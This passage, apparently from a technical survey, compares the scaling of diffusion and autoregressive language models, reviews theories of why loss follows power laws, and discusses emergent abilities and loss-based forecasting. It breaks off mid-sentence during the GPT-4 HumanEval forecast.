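The table shows how many times more compute each kind of model needed than an autoregressive model for the same loss, at 10²⁰ FLOP.

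| Model | Scored with the bound | Scored with exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32, one network | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, encoder-decoder | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16, encoder-decoder | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8, encoder-decoder | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, encoder-decoder | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The fitted laws are L = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618) for autoregressive models and L = 49.93 × C^(−0.0623) for masked models scored with the bound. They closely approximate the figure of 17.8.

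1. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the masked model's loss is 49.93 × (10²⁰)^(−0.0623) = 2.834.
2. The autoregressive law reaches that loss at C = (40.95/2.834)^(1/0.0618), or about 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
3. Dividing 10²⁰ by this gives a multiple of about 17.0.

Wang and colleagues get a multiple of 17.8 because they start from the best loss they measured at that budget, not from the fitted curve. Rounding also matters, since an error of 0.00005 in one exponent changes the multiple by nearly 4%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 17% in compute.

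The multiples are therefore less precise than they look. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) used the same text collection and tokenizer with a different network design and got a multiple of about 14, also using the bound.

### What the lower multiples mean

The drop from 17.8 to 12.8 required no new training. Measurement error explains only part of it, and much of the improvement may come from generating tokens in a better order. The bound applies to a model that reveals tokens in random order, while the exact likelihood applies to one that first reveals the position where it is most confident. Because these are different ways of generating text, the exact loss can even be higher than the bound, as it was for a model with 231 million parameters at the smallest budget (3.506 against 3.498).

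The exact likelihood also assumes that the model reveals one token at a time. The main reason to use a diffusion model is that it can reveal several at once, and the exact likelihood leaves out the errors this causes.

Smaller blocks lower the multiple partly by making the model more autoregressive. With blocks of one token, it would be an autoregressive model. Reducing the block size from 32 tokens to four lowers the multiple from 7.8 to 3.0, but the model can then reveal at most four tokens per pass, which leaves much less room for parallel generation.

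The exponents 0.0618 and 0.0623 are almost the same, so the gap is a nearly constant factor over the range tested. If both laws held at 10²⁵ FLOP, that factor would fall only from 17.0 to about 15.5.

Some evidence suggests that the gap widens instead. Wang and colleagues also trained autoregressive models and encoder-decoders with blocks of 16 and 32 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, three times the largest budget in the fit. The differences in loss were almost exactly as predicted, but all three losses were about 1.1% higher than predicted, probably because the curves were flattening towards an irreducible loss. On a flatter curve, it takes more compute to make up the same difference in loss. Applying the autoregressive law to the new losses gives compute multiples of about 7 for blocks of 16 and nearly 9 for blocks of 32, up from 6.3 and 7.8. The increase is tentative because the team tried only three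 model sizes of each kind at this budget.

The training settings may have put the masked models at a disadvantage. Every run used one learning-rate setting and batches of about 524,000 tokens, although Porian and colleagues had shown that fixed settings can distort a scaling law. Zhu and colleagues found that masked diffusion models do best with larger batches. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their fit gives an optimal batch size of 3.43 million tokens, while a law fitted to autoregressive models gives 1.02 million.

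### Whether loss is the right comparison

Sahoo and colleagues argue that a diffusion model with a worse loss can be the better choice, because loss does not measure how fast a model generates text. They compared masked diffusion with two other designs. Duo replaces tokens with random tokens instead of masks, so it can revise a token several times. Eso-LM can store and reuse computations for tokens it has already revealed, as autoregressive models do. Duo needed about 23 times the compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss, and Eso-LM about 32 times. These multiples are not strictly comparable, because each kind of diffusion model has its own bound on the loss.

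They then measured speed and quality together, using another language model, Llama-2, to score how natural the generated text was. The autoregressive models produced the best text but were the slowest. Above about 200 tokens per second, Duo or Eso-LM produced the best text at any given speed, despite their having the worst losses.

At a larger scale, Sahoo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on 2.1 trillion tokens:

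| Model | ARC-Easy, science questions (%) | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 72.7 | 62.9 |
| Masked diffusion | 50.5 | 58.8 |
| Duo | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| Eso-LM | 46.0 | 33.4 |

The autoregressive model scored well above the others on science questions and on the five other tests of that type. Duo scored highest in mathematics after fine-tuning, but its lead was 2.9 points, or about 38 of 1,319 problems. All the models wrote their mathematics answers one token at a time from left to right, so this result does not show that Duo could keep its accuracy at high speed.

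In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models with lower loss generally scored higher on eight tests, but the compute gap between the masked and autoregressive models was smaller for accuracy than for loss. The model that masks the whole text averaged 40.9% with 10²⁰ FLOP, while the autoregressive model averaged 40.5% with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a third as much. To match the autoregressive model's loss, the masked model needed 12.8 times as much compute. The averages are noisy and all the models were small, so the factor of about three for accuracy is only a rough estimate.

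### Many passes over the same text

All these comparisons assume plenty of new text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when text is scarce but compute is abundant. They trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens for up to 800 passes over the data.

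After a single pass over 100 million tokens, the autoregressive model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model, 7.07 compared with 10.65. With many passes, the diffusion model did better. The best autoregressive model had a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. By then the autoregressive models had begun to overfit, while the diffusion models showed no sign of it.

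Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text to autoregressive and diffusion models. The constant R*, which measures how long repetition stays useful, was about 32 for autoregressive models and 513 for diffusion models. By the formula, training an autoregressive model on a text 100 times is equivalent to training it once on about 31 times as much new text. For a diffusion model, the equivalent is about 91 times as much.

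They also estimated the compute at which diffusion overtakes autoregression, given U distinct tokens:

C ≈ 190 × U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, this gives a threshold of about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in text raises it about 150-fold. For the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B, it would be around 10³¹ FLOP, more than 200,000 times the compute Meta used. This is a very long extrapolation, but it suggests that the crossover matters for models trained on small collections and not for those trained on most of the web.

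Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found crossovers with larger collections of text. In their main experiment, models with 1 billion parameters read 96 billion tokens, and the number of distinct tokens ranged from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones before training ended when there were up to about 1.5 billion distinct tokens, but not when there were many more. The crossover came earlier with larger models and slightly later with better text. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one trained on 1.5 billion.

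They then trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code, for about 150 passes. The diffusion model moved ahead early on one pair of programming tests and only near the end on another. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula above gives a crossover of about 10²⁴ FLOP for 10 billion tokens, so it predicts this result poorly. This may be partly because Ni and colleagues compared test scores rather than losses. In their experiments, an autoregressive model's test scores often kept rising after its loss on new text started to worsen.

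Diffusion models also overfit, but later than autoregressive models. Ni and colleagues observed this in training runs of up to 1,000 passes over the data, and overfitting began soonest when the model was large and there was little text. They also estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach its best performance.

### The dropout reply

Both teams think diffusion models benefit from training on each text in many forms. A text of 12 tokens gives an autoregressive model 12 beginnings to continue, while a diffusion model can train on it with 4,096 different patterns of masks. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested a related idea by training autoregressive models to predict each text in several orders. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 passes over the data was close to a diffusion model's.

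Gao and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that hiding part of the input prevents memorisation, and that other ways of preventing it work at least as well. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged each model's accuracy across six tests.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive, with input tokens hidden at random | 48.0 |
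| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, with 10% dropout | 51.3 |

Token dropout, which hides input tokens, gave the autoregressive model nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage, even though the autoregressive model still predicted the next token. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen internal signals during training. It did better than diffusion when applied to the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Applying it to attention stopped the overfitting but barely improved the test scores.

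Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that large autoregressive models trained on repeated text need far more weight decay than usual. This is a serious objection to the earlier comparisons, because a diffusion model that beats a badly regularised autoregressive model may not beat a well-tuned one.

Other tests of dropout gave different results, so the objection does not settle the matter. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from hiding input tokens or from dropout in attention. Ni and colleagues found that hiding input tokens and dropout both helped autoregressive models, but not enough to match diffusion models after 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues had three times as much distinct text, which favours autoregression, and 120 passes may be too few for a diffusion model to reach its best performance. A fair test would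 tune the regularisation of both kinds of model and train each until it stops improving.

### The largest diffusion models

The biggest diffusion models with published sizes are much larger than those in the controlled experiments, but most began as autoregressive models.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | February 2025 | 8 billion | Trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens |
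| LLaDA2.0-flash | December 2025 | 100 billion | Converted from Ling-flash-2.0 |
| DiffusionGemma | July 2026 | 25.2 billion (3.8 billion active) | Converted from Gemma 4 |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | August 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | Trained from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens |

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a much larger model by starting from an already trained autoregressive model. They treated it as a diffusion model with blocks of one token, enlarged the blocks in stages to 4,096 tokens, and then shrank them, to 32 tokens in the released model. They noted that diffusion models trained from scratch still lagged behind the best autoregressive models, largely because diffusion models had less training data and less mature software.

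LLaDA MoE v2 has since narrowed that gap. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an autoregressive model with the same number of total and active parameters. LLaDA MoE v2 was pretrained on about 65% as many tokens and came close to Qwen3 on several tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's and about a ninetieth of Llama 3.1 405B's. This result is better evidence that masked training can scale than results from converted models, which got much of their knowledge from autoregressive training.

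The main attraction of the converted and commercial models is their speed. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026), DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Converting Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training.

*Introducing Mercury 2.5* describes Inception's Mercury 2.5 as, to the company's knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained. If "largest" refers to parameter count, the model has more than 100 billion parameters. Inception rates its quality as comparable to that of low-cost models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Inception released its successor, Mercury 3, in October 2026. According to *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026), Mercury 3 generates over 1,000 tokens per second and beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Inception's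 benchmarks.

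## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

Scaling laws describe how loss falls but do not explain why it follows a power law. An explanation would give more reason to trust the laws at sizes that nobody has trained.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, set out what a theory of scaling must explain. Loss follows a power law rather than another curve, and does so over many orders of magnitude. The exponent for model size is about 0.076 in language but about 0.5 in image classification. Architecture hardly affects the exponent, since LSTMs and GPT-style decoders differ by a roughly constant factor over a wide range of sizes.

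Researchers have proposed several explanations, and all of them predict that loss falls as a power law. Observing a power law is therefore weak evidence for any one of them. Comparing their predicted exponents with measured ones is a stricter test.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan's theory concerns activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input. Each list is a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions. The theory assumes that these points lie near a surface, or manifold, with a smaller number of dimensions d, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N regions and fit a simple approximation in each.

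1. If N regions cover a d-dimensional surface, each has sides of length s, proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Within a region the network fits a flat piece to a smooth curve, which leaves an error proportional to s².
3. The loss above its floor grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

The exponent is therefore about 4/d. Halving the sides of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so a high-dimensional problem has a small exponent, and its power law holds over a very wide range of model sizes.

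To test this, Sharma and Kaplan measured d separately by comparing each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. On a two-dimensional surface the second is typically 1.41 times as far away, but in 50 dimensions only 1.014 times. For small networks trained to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, d was very close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. A simple image classifier also fitted this relation well.

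Language models did not fit the prediction that the exponent equals 4/d. An exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the smallest GPT-2. They point out that 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, because if a problem splits into independent parts, only the part with the most dimensions sets the exponent. They confirmed this in further imitation experiments. But if 4/d is only a lower limit, any d above 53 would have passed the test. Their method also tends to underestimate high dimensions, so the true mismatch may be larger.

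*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the theory to the amount of training data, where d again sets the exponent.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge comes in pieces that a model either has or lacks, such as a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list, and that models learn the most frequently used pieces first. It also assumes that the share of tokens the k-th most used piece helps predict, p_k, is proportional to k^(−(1+α)). This resembles Zipf's law, by which the k-th most common word in a language occurs about 1/k times as often as the most common one.

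Suppose that each token depends on a single skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. After n skills, the average loss is

L = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that require a skill the model still lacks. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).

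Here is a small case with α = 1, b = 4 and a = 1:

| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing | Average loss | Drop in average loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 2.176 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.174 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.018 | 0.00018 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.002 | 0.0000018 |

When α is about 1, each tenfold increase in skills removes about 90% of the remaining reducible loss. Learning the hundredth skill abruptly cuts the loss on the tokens that depend on it from 4 to 1, but barely changes the average loss. With an exponent like those found for language, such as α = 0.083, the same tenfold increase removes only about 17% of the reducible loss.

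Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem to test whether networks can behave this way. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, and the average loss followed a power law.

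There is much less evidence from real text. For six models in the open Pythia series, Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.083, leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. Skill frequencies should then fall as k^(−1.083). To find skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. Some groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell roughly as k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. That is compatible with the theory, but the central estimate implies a size exponent of 0.24, almost three times the measured one. On most tokens, the loss also improved at several model sizes rather than one. This can be consistent with the theory if most tokens need several skills, though Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth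 process might be a simpler explanation.

The theory predicts data scaling less accurately. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, the data exponent should be α/(1 + α), where α is the size exponent, so it should always be the smaller of the two. Kaplan and colleagues' size exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. The refitted Chinchilla formula has a size exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skills model also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

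### Many features in few dimensions

A model's width m is the number of values it uses to represent each token. Models have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more and widths of at most a few thousand, so they can't give every token, let alone every concept, a direction at right angles to all the others. The directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that the overlaps cause the power law.

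The argument is geometric. When v directions share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((v − m) / (m(v − 1)))

which is close to √(1/m) when v is much larger than m. For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.031. Reading out one feature picks up a little of the others, and the resulting error in the loss depends on the square of the overlap, or about 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves this part of the loss.

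Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress and then recover lists of up to 10,240 features, and adjusted the training to control the amount of superposition. With weak superposition, the networks stored the most common features and dropped the rest. The loss came from the dropped features, as in the skills theory, and followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the networks stored all the features, with some interference between them, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially or fell linearly. The exponent changed only when the frequencies were very uneven.

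In four families of open language models, the size-dependent part of the loss fell with model width m as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). Converting the Chinchilla exponent from parameters to width gives 0.88. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the analysis treated tokens as the features and examined only the final layer. Nobody has derived the 1/m law for a full trained language model.

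### Fixed exponents or exponents from data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that all the exponents are the same for today's language models, whatever the text. Their formula for the loss has four parts:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

L₀ is the loss floor, ℓ is the number of layers and τ is training time, adjusted for the learning rate. The training text mainly affects the constants. When the model's shape is optimal, width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, so the parameter count N grows as m³ and the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as N^(−1/3).

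The training-time exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. To become more confident, a network has to increase the typical size of its scores, B. The remaining loss is proportional to 1/B, because in some cases the top scores are always nearly tied. Training increases B at a rate set by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/B². B³ therefore grows in proportion to training time τ, so B grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) found growth close to this rate in some of Pythia's attention heads but not in its final layer.

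If training time grows in proportion to the amount of text, the data exponent should also be 1/3. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, are both close to this value. However, Ardalani and colleagues' exponents changed with the training text, and anyone proposing universal exponents has to explain this variation or attribute it to fitting errors. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) also finds that limited width produces the scaling, but its law depends on how uneven the word frequencies are. Its model predicts each token from only the one before it, so it is far simpler than a real language model.

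### Correlations and context

A theory that derives exponents from text ought to be able to predict them for a particular text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the data exponent. They use two measurements:

- **Uncertainty.** Hₙ is the average uncertainty (the conditional entropy) about the next token given the n tokens before it. It falls towards a limit H∞, and the difference shrinks as n^(−γ).
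- **Correlation.** The strongest statistical link between tokens that are n positions apart weakens as n^(−β). (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

The derivation asks how far back a model can usefully look after training on D tokens:

1. Random variation in a sample of D tokens is proportional to D^(−1/2).
2. A model can detect a correlation only if it stands out from this noise, so n^(−β) must be larger than about D^(−1/2). The longest usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
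3. If the model quickly learns to make good use of the context within that range, its remaining loss is the uncertainty at the edge of the range. Putting the usable context into n^(−γ) gives D^(−γ/(2β)).

The data exponent is γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this formula on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
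|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, five smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, all datasets used in the fit | 0.149–0.175 (12) | 0.147–0.161 (8) |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long and reduces the reducible loss by about 35%. The predictions agree well with the measurements, although the predicted and measured ranges for TinyStories barely overlap once the fit includes all 12 datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some drift because the usable context eventually reaches the longest input the model accepts.

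This is the most demanding of the tests, since no constant in the formula comes from the loss curve it predicts. However, the prediction still depends on trained models as well as text. The team estimated γ from the models' losses because counting how often each token follows every possible context is infeasible. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the central estimate for WikiText is based on only three context lengths.

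The usable contexts in these experiments were also only a few tens of tokens long. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and accept inputs of 100,000 or more, and it is unclear whether the same mechanism limits them.

### The entropy of text

All these theories concern the loss above the irreducible floor, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The floor is hard to estimate because no perfect model exists, and any real model's loss gives only an upper limit on it.

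In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a human reader instead. The reader guessed a passage of English one letter at a time, trying again after each mistake, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. With 100 characters of context, he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He could give only a range because the guesses showed how the reader ranked the letters, but not how probable each one seemed. At roughly four characters per token, this is a loss of 1.7 to 3.6 nats per token. The refitted Chinchilla floor of 1.82 falls within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would too.

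The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Shannon's data in 1990 and noticed that uncertainty about the next character seemed to keep falling as a power of the context length. In its general form, Hilberg's hypothesis is that the total information in a text of length n grows as

H∞ × n + A × n^(1−γ)

The uncertainty about the next token is the rate at which the total entropy of a text grows with its length, n. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this rate is H∞ plus a term proportional to n^(−γ). Hilberg originally proposed γ = 0.5 and H∞ = 0, on slim evidence. If H∞ were zero, a reader with enough context could predict text almost perfectly, and the loss would have no floor above zero.

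A wrong floor can be almost invisible in the data and still ruin a forecast. Suppose a developer measures a loss of 3.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.5 at 10²² FLOP. A power law can pass through both points with any of these floors:

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Loss at 10²¹ FLOP | Loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | Loss at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 2.74 | 2.08 | 1.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.062 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 1.84 |
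| 1.7 | 0.105 | 2.72 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.151 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 2.13 |

The four curves are within 0.03 of one another at 10²¹ FLOP, so slight measurement noise would make them indistinguishable, but they differ by up to 0.39 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Subtracting a higher floor from the loss also gives a larger exponent, which may explain part of the disagreement between the theories. Liu and Gore subtract a floor and find exponents near 1/3, while Cagnetta and colleagues measured exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 without subtracting one.

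### Masked prediction and sudden abilities

The tests on text all used autoregressive models, but most of the theories should also cover masked ones, because the manifold, skills and superposition arguments don't depend on which token the model predicts. An encoder might have a different d or set of skills, but these studies measured neither. The language-statistics derivation applies only to next-token prediction as it stands. The correlation between two tokens at a given distance is the same whichever one the model predicts, so β should apply to masked models too. But γ describes uncertainty given earlier text, and a masked model would need a new measurement of uncertainty given text on both sides.

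The theories differ more on whether abilities can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. The skills theory was designed to allow this, and weak superposition also allows it because a network either stores a feature or drops it. Strong superposition and the manifold theory suggest gradual improvement, as interference fades or the regions shrink. In the language-statistics theory, context at each distance becomes useful only after a certain amount of training text, but this threshold isn't tied to a particular ability. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that found breakthroughs in groups of examples, hidden by the average loss.

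No theory can yet predict the loss at which a particular ability will appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest trying to do this by estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. If a skill helps with one token in 10 million and takes 10,000 examples to learn, a model should acquire it after about 100 billion tokens. For an ability such as writing a working computer program, nobody knows either number, and the ability probably depends on many skills that build on one another. The other theories predict only the average loss, and a fall in that average from 2.0 to 1.9 could come from many combinations of improvements.

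## Studies of how loss relates to performance on tasks

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but users usually care whether a model can do particular tasks, such as adding two numbers or passing an exam. Scores on some tasks also rise smoothly with scale, as many of GPT-3's few-shot scores did. Scores on other tasks stay near chance while compute grows by orders of magnitude, and then climb. A laboratory that can forecast only the loss of its next model may therefore not know which tasks that model will be able to do.

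### Abilities that appear at a certain scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples from published tests. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when its score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing. Versions with 70 to 280 billion parameters, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did far better.

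A third example concerns the choice between autoregressive and masked training. GPT-3's developers had suggested that processing text from left to right might explain its failure on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Chinchilla also failed the test. But PaLM, another left-to-right model, beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Greater scale was therefore enough to beat chance without masked training, although a masked model might have needed less.

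Wei and colleagues say that better data or training could lower the scale at which an ability appears. For instance, fine-tuning on written instructions hurt Google's models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP of training, but other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller T5-type models.

Some of the sharpness may also come from gaps between model sizes. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steady rise in score over that range would look like a single jump.

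### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of n tokens earns credit only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ pⁿ

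For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

If an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, raising accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.95 raises exact match from 11% to 60%. The earlier rise from 0.5 to 0.7 is larger but adds less than 3 points. Small test sets make the improvement look even more abrupt. A model with 0.5 accuracy per token gets about one answer in 1,000 right. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times out of ten and seem to lack the ability.

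Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy turned out to be above chance. (Independence between tokens is false, as they acknowledge, but accuracy did fall with the length of the answer roughly as the formula implies.)

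They also looked at BIG-bench tasks that an earlier annotator had marked as emergent. Over 92% of these cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match or picking the right multiple-choice option. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use these measures overall, because if most do, most emergent tasks will too. It is more convincing that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives the options.

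Wei and colleagues had also found that, on six emergent BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. They thought this improvement didn't explain the jumps in scores on classification tasks, and they couldn't use it to predict where a jump would happen.

A jump in exact match matters even if per-digit accuracy improves smoothly, because someone adding up an invoice needs every digit to be right. The metric argument is useful because it suggests a way to forecast the jump. Researchers can measure per-digit accuracy, p, in small models, extrapolate it to larger ones, and raise it to the nth power to predict exact match on n-digit answers. This works only if p improves smoothly.

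### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 smaller training runs, using models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Across 12 datasets, models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size and how many tokens they were trained on.

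Scores on eight of the datasets improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues suspect that these tasks are harder. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole reason, because scores on the reading test RACE, which is also multiple-choice, improved from the start.

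The threshold survived a change of metric. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, the probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but this can happen without a model learning any answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and lower is better. A model that puts 0.7 on an option chosen at random and 0.1 on each of the others averages 1.02. It can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues' models didn't beat 0.75 until they crossed the threshold. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability is growing smoothly, including in the LaMDA comparison, unless the score is better than a uniform guess.

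The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the evidence that equal loss gives equal scores. The 28 smaller runs all stayed close to chance on the four hard tasks, so only the three long runs show what happens below a loss of 2.2. The 2.2 threshold also applies only to this tokenizer and mix of text.

Other work has found abrupt changes without all-or-nothing scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained models to add numbers and tested them on lengths not seen in training. It replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, but the runs still fell into two separate groups. A laboratory that trains only one model at each size could therefore mistake random variation between runs for an effect of size. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported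 cases of emergence, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

Wei and colleagues were right that some abilities can't be extrapolated from small models' scores, but model size was the wrong measure to use for a threshold. Du and colleagues note that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered text. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation works well for arithmetic and other tasks with long answers, but it doesn't account for MMLU, where the probability of the correct option is itself flat and then rises.

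### Forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made from much smaller models. For the first, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law to predict very accurately the model's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data.

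The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that ask for a short Python function. OpenAI registered it before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was

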